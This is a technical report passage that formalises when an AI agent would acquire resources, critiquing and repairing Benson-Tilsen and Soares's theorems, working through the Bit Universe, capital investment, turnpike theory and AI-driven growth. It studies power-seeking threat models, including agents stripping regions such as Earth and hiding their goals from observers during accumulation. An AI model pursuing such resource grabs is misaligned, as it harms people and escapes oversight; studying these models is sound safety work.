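That difference determines whether a resource is useful when lent. Borrowed fruit doesn't relieve anyone's hunger if they have to give it back, but a borrowed expert can teach what she knows and go home no less expert. Proficiency, unlike fruit, can therefore act as a catalyst. The difference also affects whether a resource can be copied. Coecke and colleagues prove that in any theory that conserves value in the sense above, a resource can be turned into two of itself only if it can be made from nothing.

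Benson-Tilsen and Soares's base model mixes the two patterns. It allocates resources disjointly, so only one region can receive a recipe, even though several could use it at once. It then takes the union of what the regions return, so two apples count as one, since {apple} ∪ {apple} is still {apple}. That would be reasonable for two copies of a recipe, but here it loses an apple. Giving each apple its own name avoids the loss but causes other problems.

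One problem is that a finite catalogue limits how much wealth an agent can hold. If the catalogue has names for only twenty ingots, an agent that holds all twenty gains nothing by smelting more ore. An observer might conclude that the agent stopped because it had enough, when it stopped because the model had no names for more ingots. The limit does no harm if it is far above what any plan could reach.

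Giving each unit of a resource its own name also makes it hard to model tools that replace the resources used to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention solar panels, which eventually collect more energy than it took to make them. If making a panel uses up energy1 and the panel later collects energy2, the agent never gets back the item it used, even though one unit of energy is as good as another.

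With quantities this problem goes away. The stock becomes a list of amounts, such as 40 units of energy and 3 furnaces. The shares may not add up to more than the stock, and the next stock is

(current stock) − (sum of the shares) + (sum of the returns).

When units of a resource are interchangeable, any 5 units of energy can repay a loan of 5 units. The model is also easier to solve because it has fewer possible stocks. Twenty interchangeable lumps of ore allow only 21 different stocks, from none to all, compared with over a million if each lump is named.

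Quantities also let a modeller write down diminishing returns. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, considers an agent that divides a total E of some resource, such as energy or computing, among several uses. If use *i* has weight kᵢ and gets the amount eᵢ, the value is

V = k₁ ln e₁ + k₂ ln e₂ + …

and the best division is proportional to the weights. With 100 hours of computing and weights of 3 and 1, the agent should spend 75 hours on one use and 25 on the other. The next hour then adds about 0.04 in either place, since 3/75 = 1/25, as Omohundro's rule for balancing resources requires. The example also shows that diminishing returns don't make an agent stop wanting resources. Doubling the total adds 4 ln 2, or about 2.8, whether the agent starts with 100 hours or with a million.

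Qian restricts the theory to smoothly diminishing returns and excludes thresholds and satiable goals. But machines have thresholds, so a model must count them in whole numbers, even if it measures energy on a continuous scale.

Counting furnaces doesn't distinguish between them, which matters if one is nearly worn out or in another region. Baez and colleagues faced the same choice with boats, since someone who sends out a boat has to specify which one. They built a second version of their model that identifies each boat but only counts passengers. Most models of capital could do the same, identifying each machine but recording only the amounts of materials.

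### An AI system's weights and the computers that run them

An AI system brings all these choices together. Its *weights* are the numbers that training has set, and with suitable software and computers, anyone who has a file of them can run the system. Suppose an agent has one such file and 12 computers, that running one copy of the system takes 4 computers, and that five regions have work for it. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

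Running the system doesn't change the file of weights, which lasts as long as something stores it. The computers also survive, but running them causes wear and uses electricity. They age even when switched off, and any computing time that goes unused is lost. Two regions can use the same weights at once if each has the computers to run them, but a computer fully occupied with one region's work can't do the other's.

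Copying the file costs very little compared with training the system, so it passes Romer's test for a design. Each additional computer, by contrast, costs roughly as much to build as the last one. The computers can run different programs, and they can serve distant regions over a network without being moved. The file may be good for many tasks, but it is useless without computers with enough memory to hold it.

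So the file belongs in K and the computers belong in the shares. The action "run the system" is available in region *i* if K contains the file and Rᵢ contains at least 4 computers. If the agent has H computers, each copy needs *h* of them, and *n* regions have work, the number of regions it can serve at one step is

N = the smaller of *n* and H/h, with H/h rounded down.

Here N is 3. If the modeller made the file an ordinary item in the stock, only one region could use it at a time, 8 computers would stand idle, and the model would understate the agent's capability by a factor of three. If the modeller put the computers in K along with the file, all five regions could run the system on the same 4 computers, and the model would overstate the agent's capability by two thirds.

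The formula also shows what the agent has reason to acquire. More copies of the file add nothing. Four more computers would let it serve a fourth region, but fewer than four would make no difference. An improved file that needs only 3 computers per copy would also let it serve a fourth region, without any more computers. If a thief copied the file, the owner could still use it, and the thief would still have to find 4 computers. Romer notes that law or encryption can keep program code from others, even though it is non-rival. The same protections could apply to weights.

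In this example, the AI system is a tool that the agent holds. If the system is itself the agent, more computers might also help it find better plans. The base model can't represent this benefit well because its agent already plans perfectly.

### Answers for four kinds of resource

| Question | Raw material, such as ore | Machine, such as a furnace | Know-how, such as a smelting method | Computing hardware |
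|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does use consume it? | Yes. TRᵢ leaves it out. | No, but it wears. TRᵢ returns it in worse condition. | No. | No, but it wears and uses up electricity. |
| Does it decay when idle? | Ore hardly does. Milk does, through D. | Often, unless the agent maintains it. | Not while a record survives. Skills fade and die with people. | It ages, and unused hours are lost. |
| Can it serve two regions at once? | No. Shares are disjoint. | No. | Yes. It goes into K. | No, beyond its capacity. |
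| Can the agent copy it? | No. It has to find more. | Only by building another at about the same cost. | Cheaply if written down, slowly if it is a skill. | Only by building another at about the same cost. |
| Does it fit more than one use? | Usually, until processed. | Depends on the machine, and moving it has a cost. | Often only one process, but in any region. | Many, and from a distance. |
| Name or quantity? | Quantity. | Name, with condition and location. | Name, in K or with a copying action. | Whole number, or names if condition matters. |

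A wrong answer often shows up when the modeller runs a small case and the agent does something absurd:

- A skill vanishes when lent. If it comes back at the next step, the modeller has made it rival. If it never comes back, TRᵢ fails to return it.
- Ten furnaces produce no more than one. The regions may allow only one smelting action per step, their ingots may share a name, or nothing in the model makes waiting costly.
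- The agent stores all its milk in a region where it never does anything, because items there don't decay.
- A dam built in one valley generates power in the next valley a step later. Its name needs a location.
- Agents with quite different goals all stop gathering at exactly the same total, which is the size of the catalogue.
- Copying a file triples the output of computers that were already fully occupied. The modeller has treated the hardware as know-how.

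## Proving that an agent will take resources from a region

An agent that doesn't care what happens to an orchard might leave it alone, or it might pick every apple and fell the trees for timber. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three theorems about this choice. They call an agent *indifferent* to region *i* if its utility function Uᵢ gives every state of the region the same value. Such an agent acts in the region only to achieve something elsewhere.

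### Null actions and cheap lunches

In symbols, a *null* action, which yields nothing beyond what was put into it, satisfies

TRᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ.

An action *preserves resources* if it returns everything put into it:

TRᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊇ Rᵢ.

An action can have either property without the other, as these examples from the orchard show:

| Action | Put in | Returned | Null? | Preserves resources? |
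|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean a ladder on a tree | {ladder} | {ladder} | Yes | Yes |
| Burn the ladder | {ladder} | nothing | Yes | No |
| Pick an apple | {ladder} | {ladder, apple1} | No | Yes |
| Make cider | {press, apple1} | {press, cider1} | No | No |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that null actions never have instrumental value, because they add nothing to the stock that the agent could use elsewhere. This is true only if the agent takes no other kind of action in the region. For example, pruning a tree is a null action, but it may let the agent harvest more apples later. The theorems don't have this problem because they are about whole plans, some of which contain only null actions in the region.

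A *cheap lunch* is a plan within one region that at every step returns all the resources it borrows, and at some step returns more. Picking apples with a ladder every day is an example. The plan borrows the ladder as a catalyst, without using it up, and the apples come from the orchard rather than the agent's stock. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that borrows nothing, such as gathering fallen apples by hand.

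A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it borrows only what that plan leaves free. If Pᵗ is what the lunch borrows at step *t*, then at every step

Pᵗ ⊆ Rᵗ − (the shares of all the other regions).

If the agent needs its only ladder every day to mend a roof, picking apples with it isn't compatible with the roofing plan. A free lunch is compatible with every plan because it requires no resources.

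### When taking is permitted

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and some cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal strategy *b*. Then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

If *b* already includes one, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, a new plan can replace *b*'s null actions in region *i* with the cheap lunch and keep the rest of *b* unchanged. The agent never runs short of resources, because the lunch returns whatever it takes and the null actions added nothing. At every step the agent therefore holds at least as much as it would have under *b*, so it can copy *b* in the other regions and get the same utility there. Region *i* contributes the same utility in any state, so the new plan has the same total utility as *b*.

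Because the two plans only tie, the theorem doesn't show that the agent will pick the apples. If *b* contains only null actions in the orchard, leaving the orchard alone is also optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude only that it may be very hard to rule out that an agent takes something. Ruling it out would require proving that no possible plan for the region is a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal strategy. This can't be proved where there is a free lunch, whatever the agent wants elsewhere.

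### When taking is required

Let W(d) be the total utility that a plan *d* achieves in all regions other than *i*. Let *u* be the highest value of W the agent can reach without resources from region *i*, using only its starting stock and whatever the other regions yield.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and there are a plan *b* for the other regions and a cheap lunch in region *i* such that:

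1. the lunch is compatible with *b*;
2. the lunch supplies every extra resource that *b* needs, in time for *b* to use it;
3. W(b) > u.

Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

To prove this, take any strategy *e* that has only null actions in region *i*. The region adds nothing to the agent's stock, so the agent could carry out the rest of *e* without region *i*, leaving any resources *e* allocates there unused. W(*e*) is therefore at most *u*. Following *b* and taking the cheap lunch achieves more than *u* in the other regions and the same utility in region *i*, so *e* isn't optimal.

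For example, suppose the agent values each household it feeds at 1. It can feed 20 households without the orchard and 50 with the orchard's apples. Since 50 > 20, every best plan takes something from the orchard.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δᵢ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states.

**Theorem 3.** If conditions 1 and 2 hold and W(b) > u + Δᵢ, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

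At worst, the cheap lunch leaves the region in its worst state, when null actions would have left it in its best. Even then,

W(b) + min Uᵢ > u + Δᵢ + min Uᵢ = u + max Uᵢ.

The left side is the lowest score the agent can get with *b* and the lunch, and the right side is the highest score it can get with only null actions in region *i*. If the agent that feeds 50 households values an untouched orchard at 29 more than a ruined one, it will still take something, because 50 > 49. If the difference is 30 or more, the theorem doesn't apply.

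Thorstad restates Theorem 2 in a form that can never apply. He compares an optimal plan with the same plan plus a cheap lunch, and requires the combination to have higher utility. The agent does the same things under both plans in every region it cares about, so the combination can't have higher utility. In the original theorem, *b* is a different plan that uses the extra resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares read Theorem 3 as partly confirming Omohundro's thesis. They expect most agents to have a strong incentive to take actions that produce more resources than they consume, if those resources make other actions possible. However, the theorem concerns one utility function at a time, so a claim about most agents requires checking the theorem's conditions for most goals.

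The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because a single non-null action satisfies it. An agent can satisfy it by picking one apple and leaving. It can also do so without taking anything from anyone, for example by smelting its own ore in a workshop or buying apples with its own coins.

### The Bit Universe

To show how much an agent might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares constructed a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region contains *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which turns a 0 or a 1 into X permanently and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy in a region to flip one bit there from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The agent wants 1s, and it gives each region a weight wᵢ, so that

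U = the sum over regions of wᵢ × (number of 1s in region *i*).

Burning a bit yields energy and needs no resources, so it is a "free lunch". Flipping a bit is a "null action" because it uses up energy and produces no resources.

Take three regions of three bits each, and an agent that starts with no energy:

| Region | Weight | Bits at the start |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0 | 101 |
| *f* | 1 | 000 |
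| *g* | 1 | 011 |

The agent starts with a score of 2. Without touching *h*, it can score at most 4, by burning two of the four 0s in *f* and *g* and using the energy to flip the other two. If it burns all three bits in *h*, it can flip three 0s and score 5. By Theorem 2, every best plan therefore burns at least one bit in *h*.

Every best plan burns at least two bits of *h*. With only one unit of energy from *h*, the agent can't score more than 4. With two units from *h*, it can burn one of the four 0s elsewhere, flip the other three and score 5. So the agent can leave one bit of *h* unburned without lowering its score, but not two.

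Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this pattern for regions of any size. Suppose the agent is indifferent to *h* but not to the other regions, and at least *m* bits outside *h* start as 0. Then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in *h*, or all but one. To see why, suppose an optimal strategy leaves two bits of *h*, x₁ and x₂, unburned.

- **A 0 remains outside *h*.** The agent could burn x₁ and use the energy to flip that 0, which would raise its score.
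- **No 0 remains outside *h*.** At least *m* bits there started as 0, and the agent has flipped or burned all of them. It burned at most *m* − 2 bits in *h*, which isn't enough energy for *m* flips, so it must have burned some bit *y* outside *h*. It could have burned x₁ instead and kept *y*. If *y* is then a 1, the score is higher. If *y* is a 0, the agent can burn x₂ and flip it.

The strategy can be improved in both cases, so it wasn't optimal. The argument needs two spare bits because the agent may have to burn one to save *y* and the other to flip it.

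The second case works only if the agent starts with at most one unit of energy, a condition that Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't state. Suppose it starts with two units and exactly *m* bits outside *h* are 0. It can burn *m* − 2 bits in *h*, flip every 0 and stop with two bits of *h* intact. With E units at the start, the argument needs at least *m* + E − 1 zeros outside *h*, because an agent with no 0s left to flip has no use for more energy. It also needs enough time, since the agent can burn only one bit of *h* per step.

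If the agent does care about *h*, which bits it burns depends on all the weights and on the bits' starting values. Suppose only three usable bits exist, each in its own region. The first is a 1 with weight 1, the second is a 0 with weight 2, and the third is a 0 with weight 3. The agent gets its highest score, 1 + 3 = 4, by burning the second bit to flip the third. Burning the first bit instead would give a score of 3. The agent burns the second bit, even though it cares more about that bit's region than about the first bit's, because the second bit is 0 and adds nothing to the score.

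Even so, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in *h*. If there were two, the agent could burn one and use the energy to flip the other. So *h* ends up almost entirely 1s and Xs, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent doesn't leave *h* alone, whatever its values are. That conclusion depends on the kind of goal they chose for the Bit Universe, which counts 1s. Their general model also allows goals that favor a particular pattern. Suppose that in the three-region example the agent valued the original pattern 101 in *h* at 10 and any other pattern at 0. Burning bits there could add only 1 to its score elsewhere, so it would leave *h* exactly as it was.

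The three-region example also shows that Theorem 3 can miss cases in which the agent takes resources. If *h* has a weight of 0.4, then Δ is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the theorem doesn't apply because 5 is less than 4 + 1.2. But the agent's best plan is to burn the 0 and one of the 1s in *h*, along with one 0 elsewhere, for a total of 5 + 0.4 = 5.4. If it burned nothing in *h*, it could reach only 4 + 0.8 = 4.8. The theorem misses this case because it allows for the loss of three 1s in *h*, while this plan loses only one.

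### Solar panels and furnaces are not cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares intended cheap lunches to represent actions that "pay for themselves", such as making solar panels. But their definition requires every single step to return all its inputs, and the first step in making a panel doesn't. Suppose a panel takes 3 units of energy to build in a desert and then collects 2 units per step:

| Step | Action in the desert | Put in | Returned | Preserves resources? |
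|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | build | 3 units of energy | panel | No |
| 1 | collect | panel | panel, 2 units of energy | Yes |
| 2 | collect | panel | panel, 2 units of energy | Yes |

By step 2 the panel has collected 4 units of energy, more than the 3 units used for it at step 0. The plan still isn't a cheap lunch, because step 0 itself returned none of those 3 units. Recording energy by quantity instead of by name makes no difference, since the 3 units are missing after step 0 either way. Only an agent that already has a panel has a cheap lunch here.

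Theorem 2 also doesn't apply to the clock-mender with the furnace, because smelting returns the furnace and an ingot but not the ore. Yet that agent can't repair its clock without smelting, and it is indifferent to the workshop where it smelts. Most production similarly uses up material or fuel from the producer's own stock. As stated, the theorems cover an agent that picks fruit with a ladder or collects energy from an existing panel, but not one that uses up some of its resources to obtain others.

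The proof of Theorem 1 would fail if the plan only had to return everything by its last step, because the agent may need the 3 units elsewhere before the panel has replaced them.

### Extending the theorems to investment

Theorems 2 and 3 have a simple repair, which is original to this report. Their proofs use the cheap lunch only to show that the agent can carry out *b*, so a modeller who can show this another way, for instance by tracing the plan step by step, doesn't need a cheap lunch.

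**Repaired theorem.** Let *d* be any feasible strategy, including its actions in region *i*. If W(d) > u + Δᵢ, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

The proof is the same as before. A strategy with only null actions in region *i* scores at most u + max Uᵢ. Strategy *d* scores at least W(d) + min Uᵢ, which is more.

Suppose the agent with the solar panel starts with 3 units of energy and cares about a town with ten dark lamps. Each lamp takes one unit to light permanently and is then worth 1. Without the desert, the agent can light three lamps, so *u* is 3. If it builds the panel and collects energy for five steps, it can light all ten. Since 10 > 3, every best plan includes a non-null action in the desert. If the agent also valued an untouched desert at 5, and could never restore it, the theorem would still apply, because 10 > 3 + 5. If it valued the untouched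 desert at 8, the agent would do better to leave the desert alone, scoring 11 instead of 10.

The repaired theorem also applies to the clock-mender. Without the workshop, *u* is 0. The plan that smelts an ingot and hangs it in the clock scores 1, so every best plan includes a non-null action in the workshop.

A modeller who knows how *d* leaves region *i* can use a sharper condition. If *s* is the region's final state under *d*, it is enough that

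W(d) + Uᵢ(s) > u + max Uᵢ.

In the Bit Universe example with a weight of 0.4 on *h*, the left side is 5.4 and the right side is 5.2. The sharper condition therefore proves that the agent burns something in *h*, which Theorem 3 couldn't prove.

Theorem 1 needs a different fix. The agent can add an investment to an optimal strategy without loss if the strategy doesn't otherwise need the invested resources, or needs them only after the investment has returned them. For example, an agent with 3 units of energy that it would never otherwise use can build the panel and still have an optimal strategy.

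The definition of a null action also needs care once a model includes decay, wear and know-how. The proofs assume that an agent which takes only null actions in a region could do just as well without it. Each of the following cases breaks that assumption or the definition:

- A cold cellar returns the milk put into it and nothing else, so storing milk there is null. But the milk would have soured anywhere else.
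- Heating an empty furnace turns furnace3 into furnace2. Since furnace2 wasn't put in, the action counts as non-null, although the agent has gained nothing.
- Studying a mine may teach the agent a technique that goes into the shared set K. The action returns nothing to the stock, so it counts as null, but the agent can use the technique everywhere.

A better definition for such models is that an action is null if it leaves the agent with no more useful stock or know-how than leaving the share idle would have.

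### What the repaired theorem leaves open

The repaired theorem covers investment, but it proves little more than that an agent takes what improves its best plan. For an indifferent agent, the theorem's condition is necessary as well as sufficient, provided that HALT yields nothing in region *i*. If no feasible strategy achieves more than *u* outside region *i*, an agent that reaches *u* while always choosing HALT in the region is following an optimal strategy and takes nothing from it.

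Sienicki and Sienicki note that having more policies to choose from does not necessarily raise the best value an agent can reach. The agent is certain to take something from region *i* only if its best plan overall scores strictly higher than its best plan that takes only null actions there. The repaired theorem is even less surprising than the original ones, which Thorstad calls "not especially surprising".

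Applying the theorem therefore requires showing that its condition holds. When MIRI announced the paper, it informally described the condition as a requirement that the resources be useful enough to outweigh what the agent gives up to extract them. The condition fails if the agent can already achieve everything it wants without the region, or if extraction uses up as much as it yields. If a panel took 3 units to build and broke after collecting 2, for example, the agent with the lamps would do better not to build it.

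Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the condition very probably holds for Earth. They cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per day, and that the biomass on an average square metre holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. They find it implausible that a superintelligent machine would use more resources collecting this energy than it gained. However, the figures measure only the energy available and don't subtract what the machine would use to collect it.

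They answer the objection that far more energy is available in space by saying that the agent could take both. This is correct within their model, where the agent can act in every region at each step. An agent with only one digging machine couldn't use it on Earth and in the asteroid belt at the same step. But the model has no deadline, so the agent could finish with the asteroids and then send the machine to Earth. It loses nothing by waiting, so Earth is safe only if digging there would use up more than it yields or damage something the agent values.

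## Working out when building capital pays

Whether a plan to build a machine meets the condition of the repaired theorem usually depends on time, because the agent uses resources to build the machine now and benefits from it later. The base model does not show this because it has no deadline.

### A harvester with a deadline

The following example is original here and adapts the Bit Universe. Two source regions hold six bits each. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which yields 1 unit of energy by hand or 2 units with a harvester. The agent starts with no energy. It can build a harvester in a third region for 2 units, and the harvester works from the next step on. The harvester survives use, but it can serve only one source region at a time. The agent's utility is the energy it holds at the end. (A strict modeller would add a region that stores the energy, like the miser's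 vault.)

An agent that never invests gets 2 units per step until the bits run out after six steps, when it holds 12.

An agent must collect 2 units before it can get a harvester. At step 1 it burns one bit by hand in each region and holds 2 units. At step 2 it spends both on the harvester and burns two more bits by hand, so it holds 2 again. From step 3 on, it gets 2 units each step from the region with the harvester and 1 from the other, so it holds 5 units after step 3, 8 after step 4, 11 after step 5 and 14 after step 6.

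Suppose the agent instead spends the 2 units on a better method of burning bits. The method doubles the yield, as the harvester does, but it is non-rival know-how, so both regions can use it at once. From step 3 the agent gets 4 units per step.

| Deadline | No investment | One harvester | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 steps | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 steps | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| 6 steps | 12 | 14 | 18 |
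| None | 12 | 20 | 20 |

The harvester takes 2 units to build and adds 1 unit per step, so it has to work for two steps to break even. With a deadline of three steps it works only once, so the agent does better not to build it. With four steps the two plans tie, and with five the agent builds. In general, a machine that takes *c* units to build and adds *e* per step produces a net gain only if it works for more than *c*/*e* steps. A method that takes the same number of units and adds *e* per step in each of *n* regions has to work for more than *c*/(*ne*) steps. A short deadline can therefore remove the motive to build, even for an agent that always wants more energy.

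Without a deadline, the agent burns only two bits by hand, to get the 2 units it needs to build the harvester. It waits to burn the other ten until the harvester is built, because each will then yield twice as much. Its total is 2 − 2 + 20 = 20. The total with know-how is the same, but the harvester plan takes 12 steps instead of 7 because one harvester has to visit the regions in turn. Rivalry therefore reduces the agent's total by 4 units when the deadline is six steps, but doesn't reduce it when there is no deadline.

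A second harvester would let the agent work both regions at the higher yield. With a deadline of six steps, the agent can build the first harvester at step 2 and the second at step 3, and finish with 15 units instead of 14. By the same calculation, the second harvester also increases the total when the deadline is seven, eight or nine steps. At ten steps it makes no difference to the total, and beyond that it is a waste because one harvester has time to do all the work. An agent with unlimited time therefore builds fewer machines than one with a moderate deadline.

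### Impatience

A deadline cuts off the future at one point, while an impatient agent discounts it gradually. Suppose that the agent values energy when it gets it, that each step of delay multiplies the value of a unit by *q*, and that the bits never run out. A harvester then costs 2 units now and adds 1 unit at every later step, which is worth

q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q).

This exceeds 2 only if *q* is above 2/3. The method adds 2 units per step, so it is worth developing if *q* is above 1/2. An agent with *q* = 0.6 would develop the method but not build the harvester.

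Bostrom's argument that impatience would not stop expansion leaves out a constant for the wait between an investment and its return. In this example, that constant can make the investment not worth making at any date.

The same calculation applies to an agent that is perfectly patient but may be interrupted. If each step has a 40 per cent chance of being the last, and energy the agent has already collected still counts after an interruption, a unit of energy due one step later is worth 0.6 units now.

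### Machines that help to make machines

In a world of twelve bits, even the best investment soon has no bits left to work on. Growth can continue for longer if machines help produce more machines. The mathematician John von Neumann first presented a model of such growth at Princeton in 1932 and set it out in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945).

The model consists of a list of goods and a list of processes. In one unit of time, each process uses fixed amounts of some goods and produces fixed amounts of others. A machine that survives use is both an input and an output, so running a harvester uses a harvester and produces a harvester and some energy. Von Neumann handled wear by treating each stage of wear as a different good, much as furnace3 becomes furnace2 in the extended base model. He split any process that takes several units of time into one-unit steps, with an unfinished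 product passing from each step to the next.

He then looked for a mix of processes that lets the whole economy expand without changing its proportions. If every quantity grows by the factor α at each step, then for every good

α × (amount used) ≤ (amount produced).

Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that α has a single value, which depends only on the available processes. Several mixes may achieve it. The value can be below 1, in which case the economy shrinks because its processes use up more than they make.

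The harvester shows how to find α. Suppose there are unlimited bits and unlimited source regions, and the agent has stopped working by hand. Each harvester collects 2 units of energy per step, and 2 units buy another harvester. An agent that starts with one harvester and always spends everything on more of them gets this sequence:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
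| Harvesters | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Energy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

To grow by a factor of α per step, the agent needs α − 1 new harvesters for each one it has, which takes 2(α − 1) units of energy. It can use the energy its harvesters collected at the previous step, or 2/α units per current harvester. Setting these equal gives α² − α = 1, so α is about 1.62, and the mix settles at about 1.24 units of energy per harvester. If each harvester broke after two uses, the equation would be α³ = α + 1, and growth would fall from 62 to about 32 per cent per step.

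These results depend on the strong assumptions that doubling every input doubles every output, that labour and natural inputs such as the bits are available in any quantity, and that the economy reinvests everything beyond what its workers need to live.

### The turnpike theorem

Two agents in this economy have 20 steps each. One wants to end with as much energy as possible, and the other wants to end with as many harvesters as possible, for their own sake. For the first 18 steps, both do best by using all their energy to build harvesters. Either can do the same at step 19 without losing anything, since a harvester built then collects exactly the energy it took to build at step 20. Their actions have to differ only at step 20, when the second agent builds harvesters and the first doesn't.

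The *turnpike theorem* extends this pattern to economies with many goods. According to Keeler's *A Twisted Turnpike* (1970), long, efficient paths of capital accumulation stay near a path of fastest balanced growth, called a "Neumann ray", most of the time. The theorem is named after turnpikes because a driver on a long journey will usually go out of her way to join a fast road and leave it only near her destination.

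Building a harvester is worthwhile in the harvester economy if a unit of energy is worth 1 and a harvester 3.24. Running a harvester turns a value of 3.24 into 5.24, and building one turns energy worth 2 into a harvester worth 3.24, so both multiply value by 1.62. A unit of energy left idle is still worth 1 at the next step, 38 per cent less than the 1.62 it would have been worth if used to build a harvester.

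An agent can accept some loss in moving to the fastest-growing mix and in leaving it. Suppose it loses half of what it could otherwise have had, however long the plan is. A rival plan that loses a tenth of its value at each of N steps keeps at most 0.9ᴺ of what was possible. It can match the first plan only if 0.9ᴺ is at least 0.5, so it can have at most 6 such steps, whether the plan lasts 20 steps or 2,000. The theorem needs further conditions to ensure that a plan that avoids such losses also settles near the fastest-growing mix, as it does here within a few steps.

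Keeler uses a version of the theorem that excludes *joint production*, meaning processes with more than one output. A process that yields both energy and the used harvester that collected it is joint production. A modeller who wants to treat used machines as outputs therefore needs a version that allows joint production, such as the one the economist Roy Radner proved in 1961.

Keeler studied how much of the theorem still holds when the available processes change over time, as they do when technology improves. He found that, under an extra condition, the prices associated with different efficient paths still converge. Discounting also weakens the result. In *The von Neumann Facet and the Turnpike Properties*, Takahashi analyzed a model with many capital goods in which every best path stays near a steady state. The path stays as near as one likes if the agent is patient enough, so the result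 has little bearing on a very impatient agent.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) mentions turnpike theory as earlier work on convergent behaviour, but applying the turnpike theorem to power-seeking is this report's inference. If an agent's situation meets the theorem's conditions and its deadline is far away, its final goal has little influence on which capital it accumulates until near the end. An observer would therefore learn little about the goal from the first 18 of 20 steps. This conclusion is stronger than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's because it picks out a particular mix of machines. It also helps explain why an agent would acquire a lathe, which an argument for acquiring resources in general does not. The agent has reason to build a lathe early if lathes belong to the fastest-growing mix, and to leave the paperclip press until last.

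The inference covers only goals about what the agent has at the end. It doesn't cover an agent that wants a forest undisturbed throughout, or one that can fully satisfy its goal without growing. It also fails where growth soon reaches a natural limit. In the world with twelve bits, the agent builds one or two harvesters and then has no use for another.

### Know-how that helps to produce know-how

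Von Neumann's list of processes is fixed, so his economy can grow but cannot develop new technology. Growth economists usually add an equation for technology. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what happens when machines can do the work in production, research or both.

Production comes first. Let M be the stock of machines and A the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the economy reinvests a share *s* of its output and a share *d* of its machines wears out each year, then

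growth rate of M = sA − d.

With A = 0.5, *s* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.05, the stock grows by 15 per cent a year as long as those numbers hold. If better designs raise A to 1, the growth rate rises to 35 per cent, so growth keeps speeding up as long as technology keeps improving.

This acceleration can make building capital worthwhile even for an impatient agent. An agent with *q* = 0.6 refuses a harvester that adds 1 unit per step but would accept one that added 2. Trammell and Korinek show that if A keeps growing at a constant rate, investors with a fixed discount rate don't cut their saving fast enough to stop the acceleration, unless their appetite for further consumption falls quickly enough as consumption rises.

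Scarce natural resources do slow growth down. Suppose output is

Y = A × Mᵃ × W¹⁻ᵃ,

where W is a fixed amount of land and *a* measures how much machines contribute. If the economy reinvests a constant share of its output, output eventually grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as A. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in the economy below 5 per cent. With *a* = 0.95, output grows 20 times as fast as technology. With *a* = 1/3, roughly the share of capital today, it grows only 1.5 times as fast. This growth is steady instead of accelerating, but if technology improved by 2 per cent a year it would still amount to 40 per cent. Trammell and Korinek add that if production cannot do without some fixed resource, that resource will in the end hold output back much more severely.

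For technology itself, the standard equation is

growth rate of A = θ × Rˡ / Aᵇ,

where R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent *l* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* is positive if ideas become harder to find as A rises. With *b* = 1 and constant effort, A grows by the same amount every year. It might go from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, so that growth falls from 100 per cent to 50 and then 33. To keep growth steady, effort has to keep rising. A then grows *l*/*b* times as fast as R.

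That ratio can be estimated from history. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 1/3 for the whole economy, so research effort has to grow by 3 per cent a year for technology to keep growing by 1 per cent a year. For semiconductors the estimate is about 5, if the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere.

Now let the researchers be AI systems running on a fixed stock of computers. Better algorithms allow more copies to run, so R is proportional to A and

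growth rate of A is proportional to Aˡ⁻ᵇ.

- If *l* is less than *b*, ideas become harder to find faster than the copies multiply, and growth fades.
- If they are equal, growth stays constant.
- If *l* is greater than *b*, growth speeds up.

The original version of Trammell and Korinek's review illustrates the last case with a growth rate proportional to A. If A doubles in the first year, it doubles again in the next six months, again in the three months after that, and reaches infinity at the end of the second year. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some assumption of the model must fail before then.

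Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test for this case, which is whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it. Trammell and Korinek report that it has grown slightly faster, so the ratio for software is above 1. They also give two reasons why the feedback might still stall. Some research consists of experiments that must be done in sequence, which may limit the rate of progress however many researchers there are. Research may also need data that only real economic activity produces, in which case a million virtual researchers would spend much of their time waiting for it.

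Machines and know-how can reinforce each other as well. Suppose machines do some of the research, so that Mˣ takes the place of Rˡ. Ignore land, and let output be A × Mᵃ with labour fixed. If the stock of machines stays proportional to output, then M is proportional to A raised to the power 1/(1 − a). Growth in A therefore speeds up if

x/(1 − a) > b.

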